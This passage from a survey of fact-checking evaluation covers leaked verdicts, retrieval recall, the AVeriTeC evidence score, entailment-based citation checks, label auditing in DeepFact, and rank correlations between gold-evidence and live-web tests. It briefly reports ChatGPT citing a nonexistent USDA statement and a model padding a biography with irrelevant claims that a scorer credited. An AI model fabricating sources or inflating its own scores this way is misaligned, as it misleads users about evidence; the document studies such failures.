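Blocking fact-checking sites stops only some leaks, because other websites repeat what fact-checkers publish. In MultiFC, one verdict reached the evidence through Pinterest. Of the claims that Glockner and colleagues' program flagged, 2,268 had no search result from a fact-checking site, and the program caught them only by phrasing.

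Archiving makes a test repeatable, but the archive can preserve leaked verdicts. During the 2024 AVeriTeC competition, Schlichtkrull and colleagues found that the archived collection contained fact-checks of some of the test claims. They later released a cleaned version, so the competition's scores aren't strictly comparable with newer ones. On the live web, researchers can miss such a leak unless they save every page the checker read.

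Fang and Mackenzie (2026), in *FactSearch*, try to make live search more repeatable. Their checker runs the open-source software SearXNG on the researcher's own computer and sends two queries per claim to five search engines, including Brave and DuckDuckGo. The researcher can record and keep the settings, and there is no fee per search. But other companies own the engines, and Fang and Mackenzie expect results to change as the web and search indexes change. They do not report repeated runs, which would show how stable the set-up makes the results.

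Fang and Mackenzie's comparison of FactSearch with an older checker, FacTool, illustrates the problem. With GPT-4, FactSearch was right on 91.1% of claims and FacTool on 84.1%, a difference they attribute partly to broader search. But they copied FacTool's results from its 2023 paper, so the two systems searched the web years apart. The percentages are also consistent with different numbers of claims, about 233 for FacTool and 168 for FactSearch, so the systems were probably graded on different lists. On the 50 whole answers, FactSearch got one more right than FacTool.

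Researchers could avoid leaked fact-checks by running checkers on new claims before anyone publishes a verdict, saving the pages, and adding the labels later. They would have to wait for the labels, and the saved pages would lack any evidence that appeared afterwards.

### Scoring the search by itself

A final verdict isn't enough to judge how well the search worked, so some researchers score the search separately. *FactIR* (V and Setty, 2025) uses 100 claims from the logs of Factiverse, a commercial fact-checking service, and 1,413 relevance judgements by professional fact-checkers and people with journalism backgrounds. A document counts as relevant if it can help support or refute the claim. For "Keto diet can cure cancer", a study of the diet as a cancer treatment is relevant even if it disproves the claim, but a page on the diet's general benefits is not.

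Each method then searched 90,047 documents. The table shows recall, the share of a claim's known relevant documents that appear among the top results.

| Search method | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (matches words) | 25% | 42% | 78% |
| Snowflake (compares meaning) | 30% | 48% | 80% |
| BM25, reordered by the best second model | 28% | 44% | 78% |

Even with the best method, a verifier that reads five documents would get less than a third of the known relevant ones. If a claim has ten relevant documents, no method can score above 50% on the top five. However, one good document may be enough to settle a claim.

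The labels also cover only about 14 documents per claim, mostly found by Factiverse's search, so a method gets no credit for finding a useful page that nobody judged. Relevance is a weaker requirement than sufficiency or reliability. The newspaper article with the wrong cost of the tunnel would count as relevant, and so would a leaked fact-check.

### The AVeriTeC score

Schlichtkrull and colleagues wanted a score that credits a verdict only when the evidence is also adequate. One reason for such a score is that a correct verdict can come with made-up evidence. ChatGPT, for example, correctly judged a claim about the vitamins in dandelion greens to be supported, but cited a US Department of Agriculture statement that doesn't exist.

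To judge evidence, they compare the checker's questions and answers with those the annotators recorded. A measure called METEOR, written $f$ below, gives each pair of texts a score from 0 to 1 for similar wording. An algorithm then pairs each of the annotators' items $a_1, \dots, a_n$ with a different item from the checker so that the total similarity is as high as possible:

$$u = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{m}\, \sum_{j=1}^{n} f\big(m(a_j),\, a_j\big)$$

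where $X$ is 1 for matched items and 0 otherwise. The checker gets a point for the claim if $u$ is at least 0.25 and its verdict is right.

Suppose a claim says that the Lindmoor tunnel cost 90 million euros, and the annotators refuted it with two question-and-answer pairs: "What did the tunnel cost, according to the audit office? 140 million euros" and "Where did the figure of 90 million come from? The contractor's estimate". Three checkers all answer "refuted". The similarity values are invented.

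| Checker's evidence | Evidence score | Point |
|---|---|---|
| Both facts, in similar words | (0.50 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.35 | Yes |
| "Auditors found that spending overran by 50 million euros" | (0.20 + 0) / 2 = 0.10 | No |
| The annotators' first question, with an invented answer of 200 million | (0.80 + 0) / 2 = 0.40 | Yes |

The middle checker loses its point despite sound evidence, and the last one gets a point for a fabrication. Schlichtkrull and colleagues acknowledge that the score penalises other valid routes to a verdict and doesn't measure whether an answer agrees with its source.

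The threshold is strict even for people. When a second group of annotators investigated 100 of the claims again, their questions and answers averaged only 0.22 against the originals. For example, one annotator looked up South Africa's rank in alcohol consumption, while another looked up the litres drunk per person.

The eight best teams in the 2024 competition all averaged between 0.29 and 0.35. They probably didn't find better evidence than the annotators. Their checkers could submit up to ten items with no penalty for extra ones, while annotators wrote fewer than three per claim on average. Most of these teams also searched a collection that the organisers had built partly from the annotators' questions and answers.

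The score also depends on the exact threshold. Raising it from 0.20 to 0.25 cut the original baseline checker's score from 23% to 15%. ChatGPT scored 10% at the higher threshold, although its verdicts were better than the baseline's (a macro-F1 of 0.39 against 0.23). A lower score is reasonable because ChatGPT couldn't search, but the size of the gap depends partly on how closely the threshold requires the wording to match.

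### Right verdicts on the wrong passage

Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, ask whether the passage a checker cites justifies its verdict, rather than comparing the evidence with an annotator's list. A passage can fail this test by covering the right subject but the wrong date. A checker may also combine pages about different things, such as one on the Lindmoor tunnel's opening and another on a different tunnel that cost 90 million euros.

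Their measure, the Warranted Supports Proportion (WSP), covers only claims that a system calls supported:

$$\text{WSP} = \frac{\text{"supported" verdicts whose cited passage entails the claim}}{\text{all "supported" verdicts}}$$

A separate language model decides whether the claim follows from the passage. If the program cannot recover anything a system cites, the verdict counts against the system. The table gives accuracy and WSP, both in percent, for three small models that returned a verdict and a passage in one step. 5PILS and DP provide several retrieved documents per claim.

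| Model | FEVER accuracy | FEVER WSP | 5PILS accuracy | 5PILS WSP | DP accuracy | DP WSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 88.2 | 68.7 | 71.8 | 50.2 | 57.9 | 45.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.7 | 47.8 | 76.4 | 34.9 | 67.4 | 29.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 88.7 | 49.7 | 74.8 | 44.8 | 61.9 | 37.2 |

Llama has the highest accuracy on 5PILS and DP but the lowest WSP on both. Choosing by accuracy alone would therefore select the model whose citations most often fail the test, although some of Llama's failures may come from not quoting passages in a usable form.

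The size of the gap is less certain. On FEVER and SciFact, the only evidence supplied was the sentence that human annotators had chosen, so Dey and Collomosse could compare WSP with the human labels. When WSP accepted a passage, the human label was "supported" about 98% of the time, but WSP also rejected many passages that the annotators considered good enough. For the one-step method, 88% of the "supported" verdicts matched the human label, while WSP accepted only about 52%. Most of the apparent gap on these two datasets therefore comes from WSP's strictness.

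This strictness also makes methods harder to compare. Dey and Collomosse's own method, SIFT, splits a claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, finds a passage for each part, and then checks the evidence against the whole claim. On FEVER and SciFact, WSP accepted about 61% of SIFT's "supported" verdicts, a higher share than for the one-step method, yet only 76% matched the human label. SIFT's passages seem to suit the scoring model better, but that doesn't mean its verdicts are right more often.

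5PILS and DP have no human judgements of the passages. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged a sample of SIFT's passages from Qwen without seeing the WSP results, and accepted just under half on each dataset, with wide margins of error. So the problem is probably real where a checker has to combine several documents, though WSP can't measure precisely how common it is.

Requiring better justification can reduce the number of correct verdicts. In Pavlíček and colleagues' checker, the verifier rates its own passages, and a verdict with no agreeing passage becomes "not enough information". Dey and Collomosse instead use outside scores to veto weakly justified verdicts and restore well-justified ones. For Llama on DP, SIFT with this step had a WSP of 81.5% and an accuracy of 57.7%, compared with 28.9% and 67.5% for the one-step method. Many of the lost correct verdicts had probably rested on poor evidence,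 but Dey and Collomosse acknowledge that the vetoes also remove some properly supported ones.

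## Whether scores on supplied documents predict performance on the web

To find out whether a ranking of verifiers carries over to the web, researchers would have to run the same verifiers through both kinds of test and compare the two orders. The usual measure for this is Spearman's rank correlation. For $n$ verifiers, where $d_i$ is the difference between verifier $i$'s ranks in the two tests,

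$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation is 1 if the two orders match, close to 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one reverses the other. It needs a confidence interval, because an estimate from only a few verifiers is very imprecise. If ten verifiers gave a correlation of 0.6, the 95% interval would run from about −0.1 to 0.9. With thirty verifiers, it would still run from about 0.3 to 0.8.

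A literature search in October 2026 found no study that tested whether systems rank in the same order with supplied documents and on the live web. Usmanova and colleagues compared nine systems, whose order changed with the dataset and the measure, but they gave gold evidence to only two. Deka and Singh scored twelve verifiers with gold evidence and with evidence from PubMed. On average, the trained classifiers beat the general language models by about 0.04 macro-F1 in both conditions. That is mildly encouraging, but two group averages can't show whether individual verifiers kept their order, and the test used PubMed rather than the open web. The two Gemini models that Saqlain tested were seven points apart with gold abstracts but level when they wrote their own queries.

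The remaining evidence comes from tests built for other purposes.

### Known-answer claims in research reports

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers on deep research reports, the long surveys that search agents write to answer a specialist's question. A sentence counts as supported only if sources back every part of it and no equally credible source contradicts any part. Checking the report's own citations is therefore not enough, because a cited paper may be out of date or disputed.

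The team first needed to know whether people could label such claims. They recruited PhD students who had published in fields such as public health and control theory, and gave them reports on questions from their own specialties. The team hid some claims with known answers, which they call micro-golds, among the others. Most micro-golds were sentences from the reports that the researchers had changed to add an error, such as a reversed cause and effect or a dropped qualification. The rest were narrow statements that a cited source clearly supported. The students knew that their full pay depended on hidden tests.

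Working alone, the specialists got 60.8% of the micro-golds right. They would have scored 84% by rejecting every one, because 120 of the 143 micro-golds in the test set contained a planted error. They got 56 wrong, and at most 23 of those can have been sound claims, so they missed at least 33 planted errors. The 60.8% figure describes how people handle subtle errors in long, plausible reports. It doesn't give their accuracy on ordinary claims, since only 27% of the other test claims were unsupported.

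### How Audit-then-Score revises labels

Huang and colleagues' remedy, Audit-then-Score, lets checkers dispute the labels. Each claim in the benchmark has a verdict and a written rationale. A new checker, the challenger, judges every claim. Where it disagrees with the current verdict, it submits its own verdict and rationale, and an auditor decides which rationale has the better evidence. The label $y_i$ of claim $i$ then becomes

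$$y_i^{(t+1)} = \begin{cases} \hat{y}_i & \text{if the auditor accepts the challenge} \\ y_i^{(t)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the challenger's verdict. The challenger gets its score only after these revisions.

The specialists' accuracy on the micro-golds was 60.8% when they worked unaided. It rose to 80.4%, then about 86%, then 90.9% over three rounds in which they acted as auditors. The challengers were a general research agent called SmolAgents and then two versions of the team's own checker, DeepFact-Eval, running on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. The specialists did not know how good any of the challengers was.

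Huang and colleagues report how verdicts changed in percentages that correspond to the following counts, which match the first audit.

| Specialist alone | Challenger | Specialist after the audit | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |

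The specialists chose the right side in 51 of 63 disagreements, so they were much better at judging two competing arguments than at checking a claim from scratch. The audited labels were right on 115 of the 143 claims, compared with 104 for the challenger. But the specialists corrected none of the 16 wrong labels that the challenger agreed with, because auditing depends on somebody raising an objection.

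The audits were relatively cheap. The unaided round took about two thirds of the specialists' time, and the three audits together took the rest.

### DeepFact-Eval against older checkers

DeepFact-Eval uses the whole report as context for a claim, generates several search queries, and summarises the documents it finds. It then generates follow-up questions about each document, because a summary may omit a detail needed to judge the claim. If the evidence is still insufficient, it searches once more.

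The table compares it with older checkers on 621 claims from 15 reports. All of them used GPT-4.1. The last two columns are calculated from the published precision and recall, which imply that about 61% of the claims were supported.

| Checker | Accuracy | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "supported" | 61% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
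| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37% | 77% | 57% |
| Factcheck-GPT | 55.0% | 51% | 61% | 56% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 41% | 80% | 60% |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 58% | 59% | 59% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 99% | 22% | 60% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88% | 76% | 82% |

DeepFact-Eval beat SAFE by 27.5 points of accuracy. All four older fact-checkers did worse than a program that accepts every claim. GPT-Researcher, a general research agent that the team turned into a checker, scored far higher than SAFE on accuracy but the same on balanced accuracy, because it accepted nearly every claim. SmolAgents reached 68.8% accuracy, but it is missing from the table because its published precision and recall don't fit the same mix of labels.

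The older checkers do poorly partly because they split each sentence into atomic claims, and Huang and colleagues marked the sentence as unsupported if the checker rejected any of them. A checker that accepts 80% of true atomic claims will accept a true sentence containing four of them only $0.8^4 \approx 41\%$ of the time, if its errors are independent. DeepFact-Eval avoids this problem by giving one verdict per sentence. The older checkers also read only search snippets, while the evidence for a technical claim is often spread across a paper. Reading more costs $1.16 per claim. A version that checks ten related claims together costs $0.21 per claim and scores 76.3%.

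Huang and colleagues report scores on older datasets only for DeepFact-Eval, so we can't compare how all these checkers rank on older and newer datasets. DeepFact-Eval agreed with 84.6% of the labels on 188 SciFact claims, 55% on 200 sentences from ExpertQA, and 82% on 200 claims from Factcheck-Bench. It could search the web in all three tests.

Huang and colleagues then re-examined the disagreements and raised their estimates to 94.7% for SciFact and 93.0% for Factcheck-Bench. The Factcheck-Bench figure is hard to reconcile with their appendix, where they attribute 32 of the 36 disagreements to doubtful labels. That would raise the estimate to 98%. On ExpertQA, specialists judged 30 of the disputed sentences and sided with the checker on 28. This review, like Xie and colleagues' review of FIRE's errors, covered only disagreements, so it could only raise the score.

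Some of the SciFact disputes show how a good web checker can fail a supplied-document test. One claim is that ADHD medication does not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. The abstract in the dataset supports the claim, so a verifier that reads the abstract should accept it. DeepFact-Eval rejected it because newer studies with longer follow-up report a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. The specialists also cited newer evidence in their note. If web checkers often find later studies, the best ones will rank lower against SciFact's labels than they should.

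### When a checker helps to set the labels

DeepFact-Eval was the challenger in two of the three audits, so it helped determine the labels on which it later scored 83.4%. The other fact-checkers had no such influence. Huang and colleagues ran no further audits because no other fact-checker beat DeepFact-Eval on the micro-golds. When SAFE correctly disagreed with a wrong label, its answer was marked wrong.

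A simple model shows how large this advantage could be. Suppose there are two possible verdicts, and the original labels, checker A and checker B are each right on 80% of claims, with independent errors. Only A may challenge the labels, and the auditor picks the right side in 80% of disputes.

| | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Before the audit | 68% | 68% |
| After the audit | 84% | 74% |
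| After an audit by a perfect auditor | 84% | 78% |

A ends ten points ahead of B, although the two are equally good. Even with a perfect auditor, the gap would be six points, because A never disputes a label when it makes the same error, and each shared error counts as a correct verdict for A.

An effect of this size is too small to explain a lead of 27.5 points. The micro-golds also support DeepFact-Eval, since the researchers set those answers without any checker's help. But when checkers' scores are closer, their ranking could depend on which one raised the objections.

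Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates could tune the benchmark to the habits of its challengers and auditors. They plan to have agents do most future audits, monitor accuracy on hidden micro-golds, and call specialists back once updates exceed 5% of the verdicts. They also publish each version separately so that scores from different versions aren't mixed. These safeguards should catch labels that are getting worse, but they wouldn't remove the advantage in the model above, where the comparison is still unfair even though the labels improve from 80% to about 90% correct. It would help to let every checker raise objections before any of them is scored, and to report the scores on the micro-golds alone.

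### A table with gold and self-retrieved evidence

*Multi-Sourced, Multi-Agent Evidence Retrieval for Fact-Checking* (Gong, Paris and colleagues, 2026) reports balanced accuracy with gold evidence and with retrieved evidence in one table. The paper's checker, WKGFC, searches the knowledge base Wikidata and turns to the web when that isn't enough. The table can't provide the missing rank correlation, because no verifier appears with both gold and retrieved evidence. WKGFC and FIRE searched for evidence on every dataset, while nine general language models received gold evidence on three datasets and no evidence on the other four.

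Claim-only and gold scores can be compared for the nine models. The claim-only column averages scores on FEVER, HoVer, LIAR-New (claims from PolitiFact) and AVeriTeC. The gold column averages scores on PubHealth and two sets of summaries.

| Model | Claim-only | Rank | Gold | Rank | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.5 | 1 | 73.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 60.3 | 2.5 | 62.7 | 6 | 12.25 |
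| Qwen 2.5 72B | 60.3 | 2.5 | 60.0 | 7 | 20.25 |
| GPT-4o | 60.2 | 4 | 70.0 | 2 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.3 | 5 | 68.4 | 3 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.6 | 6 | 68.1 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4 | 58.2 | 7 | 67.9 | 5 | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.2 | 8 | 54.3 | 9 | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.1 | 9 | 57.9 | 8 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 50.5, so

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 50.5}{9 \times 80} \approx 0.58$$

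with a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 0.9. Most of the correlation comes from the two smallest models, which are near the bottom on everything. Without them it falls to 0.13. So the table gives some reason to think that a weak model will be weak in both conditions, and almost none to think that the order among strong models carries over. It also compares different claims, and a claim-only score measures memory and guessing instead of search.

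WKGFC runs on GPT-4o, so the two can also be compared. GPT-4o averaged 70.0% on the three datasets when given gold evidence, and WKGFC averaged 67.0% when it searched for its own. The three-point gap doesn't fairly measure how much searching lowers scores, because the labels in the two summary datasets record whether the article supports a claim, and a web search may confirm a fact that the article doesn't mention.

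Some of the figures are also in doubt. Gong and colleagues list PubHealth under gold evidence in one table and as having no evidence in another, and leaving the dataset out lowers the correlation to 0.50. WKGFC scores 81.3% on LIAR-New in the main results but 70.8% in the table that tests its components, which would put it behind FIRE's 72.8%.

### Grounding and Search in Google DeepMind's FACTS suite

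*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for the same 15 models with a supplied document and with web search. In the Grounding part, a model writes a long answer that must rely entirely on a document of up to 32,000 tokens. In the Search part, it answers 1,884 questions that usually need several steps, and all models use the same search engine, Brave. Other language models grade the answers. The table shows accuracy and rank for seven of the 15 models.

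| Model | Grounding | Rank | Search | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 1 | 63.9% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 2 | 60.0% | 15 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 3 | 77.7% | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 4 | 83.8% | 1 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 5 | 73.2% | 6 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | 10 | 75.3% | 3 |
| o3 | 36.2% | 14 | 74.8% | 4 |

Over all 15 models, the squared rank differences add up to 538, which gives

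$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 538}{15 \times 224} \approx 0.04$$

with an interval from about −0.5 to 0.6. Taken at face value, the Grounding score predicts nothing about the Search score.

However, the way Cheng and colleagues built the Search part lowers the correlation. They removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer from memory, but didn't do this for any other model on the list. Flash came last, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a related model that probably knows many of the same facts, came thirteenth. Without these two, the correlation rises to 0.54. Declining to answer also affects the ranking, because it earns no credit. Claude 4.5 Sonnet declined 22% of the questions. If the Search ranking counts only the questions each model attempted, the correlation over all 15 models is 0.34.

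The suite is only an analogy for fact-checking, because it scores models that write answers. In Grounding, a model can fail by adding a true statement from memory, which a verifier cannot do. In Search, a model must produce a name or a number, whereas a checker is given the claim and must decide whether to accept it. The comparison shows that staying within a document and finding facts on the web are separate skills for models that write answers. o3 is near the bottom on Grounding and near the top on Search, and the choice of questions doesn't seem to explain the difference.

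### The same claims checked against the web and Wikipedia

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) is the study that comes closest to changing only the evidence. The researchers retrained a small Llama model with five published methods meant to make its answers more accurate, and scored the results with VeriScore. None of the five clearly beat the original model overall.

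The claims in 489 biographies were checked a second time with the same verifier, using passages from the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results. For the models that wrote full biographies, the share of supported claims fell by about twenty percentage points. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported, while nearly all the claims that Wikipedia supported also had support on the web. The ranking also changed, with two methods, FLAME and FactGRPO, moving from slightly below the untrained model to above it. FactGRPO's lead was statistically significant.

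This experiment ranks the models that write the claims and uses the same verifier throughout, so it doesn't test whether verifiers would rank in the same order if the evidence changed. It does show that changing the evidence affects the scores of some models more than others, even when the claims are also the same. A developer who tested FactGRPO only against Wikipedia would report a success that checking against web search doesn't confirm.

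Two of the study's researchers also tested VeriScore's reliability by independently judging 300 claims against the search results, without seeing its verdicts. They agreed on 78% of the claims they both judged, and VeriScore matched them on 84% of the claims they agreed on. It was right on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. The search results supported the other 35% of its rejections. The sample was deliberately split evenly between accepted and rejected claims, so 84% isn't its accuracy on ordinary answers.

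Splitting answers into claims adds more noise. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same answers twice with VeriScore, it produced the same list of claims both times for fewer than half of them. VeriScore also gave credit for true but irrelevant statements. One model, asked for a biography of a garden designer it had no information about, described what garden designers do, and VeriScore counted the sentences as supported. Removing irrelevant claims took 4 to 15 points off the scores of models that gave long answers, a larger change than most of the differences between the training methods.

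### How strong a correlation to expect

Scores on the two tests are almost certain to correlate somewhat, because both require the verifier to judge whether a text supports a claim. A verifier that can't do this with one clear paragraph won't do better with eight fragments from a search. If a group of verifiers ranges from very weak to excellent, the weak ones will rank near the bottom on both tests, as the two smallest models do in Gong and colleagues' table. A supplied-document test is therefore a reasonable way to discard bad verifiers.

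Choosing among the good fact-checkers is harder. The top scores on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard are so close that a new sample of claims from the same sources would change their order, so the order can't predict much about performance on the web. Wrong labels also distort the order, and MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth after Seo and colleagues corrected them. In Pavlíček and colleagues' experiment, ten models read identical packets, so the search did not differ between them, but the leader still changed from one dataset to the next.

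Noise of this kind weakens any correlation in a predictable way. If the reliability of a test is the correlation between its scores and those from a repeat with fresh claims, then

$$\rho_{\text{observed}} \approx \rho_{\text{true}} \sqrt{r_{\text{supplied}} \times r_{\text{web}}}$$

where the two $r$ are the reliabilities of the two tests. With a true correlation of 0.8 and reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, researchers would observe about 0.52. A low observed value could therefore mean that the skills differ or that the tests are noisy, and only repeated runs can separate the two explanations.

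Verifiers also differ in what they do when the search fails. A supplied-document test leaves this out, since it estimates only $a_1$, the accuracy with sufficient evidence, while web accuracy also depends on $a_0$, the accuracy without it. Let $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ be the standard deviations of $a_1$ and $a_0$ across verifiers, and suppose the two are unrelated. If the search finds sufficient evidence for a share $s$ of the claims, the correlation between $a_1$ and accuracy on the web is

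$$\frac{s\,\sigma_1}{\sqrt{s^2\sigma_1^2 + (1-s)^2\sigma_0^2}}$$

Joren and colleagues' figures suggest that $a_0$ may vary much more than $a_1$. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were three points apart on questions with sufficient passages and thirteen points apart on the others. If the standard deviation is 3 points for $a_1$ and 10 points for $a_0$, the correlation between supplied-document and web scores is 0.29 when half of the searches succeed, 0.77 when four fifths do, and 0.94 when nine tenths do. A supplied-document score therefore predicts web performance better for a team with an excellent search than for one with a poor search. The correlation is higher if verifiers with a high $a_1$ also tend to have a high $a_0$, as would be expected if both depend on general ability. It could be lower if the verifiers that read most carefully also abstain most often and the test penalises abstaining.

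Harder claims may also require other skills. According to *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026), checkers reach an F1 of about 0.7 on SciFact and a larger version of it once they have found the relevant evidence. On MedExpert, a dataset of open-ended medical claims, even the strongest models had low recall and F1. Checking these claims requires medical knowledge, reasoning across several passages, and a sense of how strong the evidence is. SciFact's short claims depend less on these skills, so a ranking of checkers on SciFact may reveal little about the skills.

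### Four scores for the same claims

Researchers could settle much of this by reporting four scores for each verifier, using the same claims, prompt and set of labels for all four.

| Condition | What the verifier receives | What the score helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| Claim-only | The claim | How much comes from memory and shortcuts |
| Gold | The claim and the passages that decide it | How well the verifier uses good evidence, compared with claim-only |
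| Fixed store | The claim and what a search of an archive returns | How much accuracy the search and its less tidy text cost, compared with gold |
| Live web | The claim and what a search returns that day | The effect of newer pages, leaked verdicts and other differences from the archive |

Usmanova and colleagues did something close to this for Claude Opus 4.8, but without the live web and with at most 63 claims per dataset. A study comparing verifiers would need many more claims and verifiers. If exactly one of two verifiers is right on 20% of the claims, measuring the difference in their accuracy to within three percentage points takes about 850 claims. Around thirty verifiers, from weak to strong, would give a usable confidence interval for the rank correlation. Researchers should calculate that interval by resampling both the claims and the verifiers.

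The researchers could limit the cost of testing thirty verifiers on the live web by saving the passages from one search and giving them to every verifier. A second run with each verifier writing its own queries would show how much the ranking depends on searching well. Repeating part of each run would measure how much the scores vary by chance. The results should list every combination of correct label and verdict, so that readers can tell an abstention from a true claim wrongly judged false.

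AVeriTeC already has human-recorded evidence and an archive for each claim, but newer claims would reduce leakage and make the claim-only score more reliable. The gold evidence should be the original passages instead of the annotators' short answers.

When gold passages are chosen because they decide the claim correctly, "supported" and "true" coincide, which hides one difference between the two tests. The study should therefore include some claims with a misleading document, such as the newspaper article on the cost of the Lindmoor tunnel, and score the verdicts against both labels. A verifier's score against one label may be a poor predictor of its score against the other.
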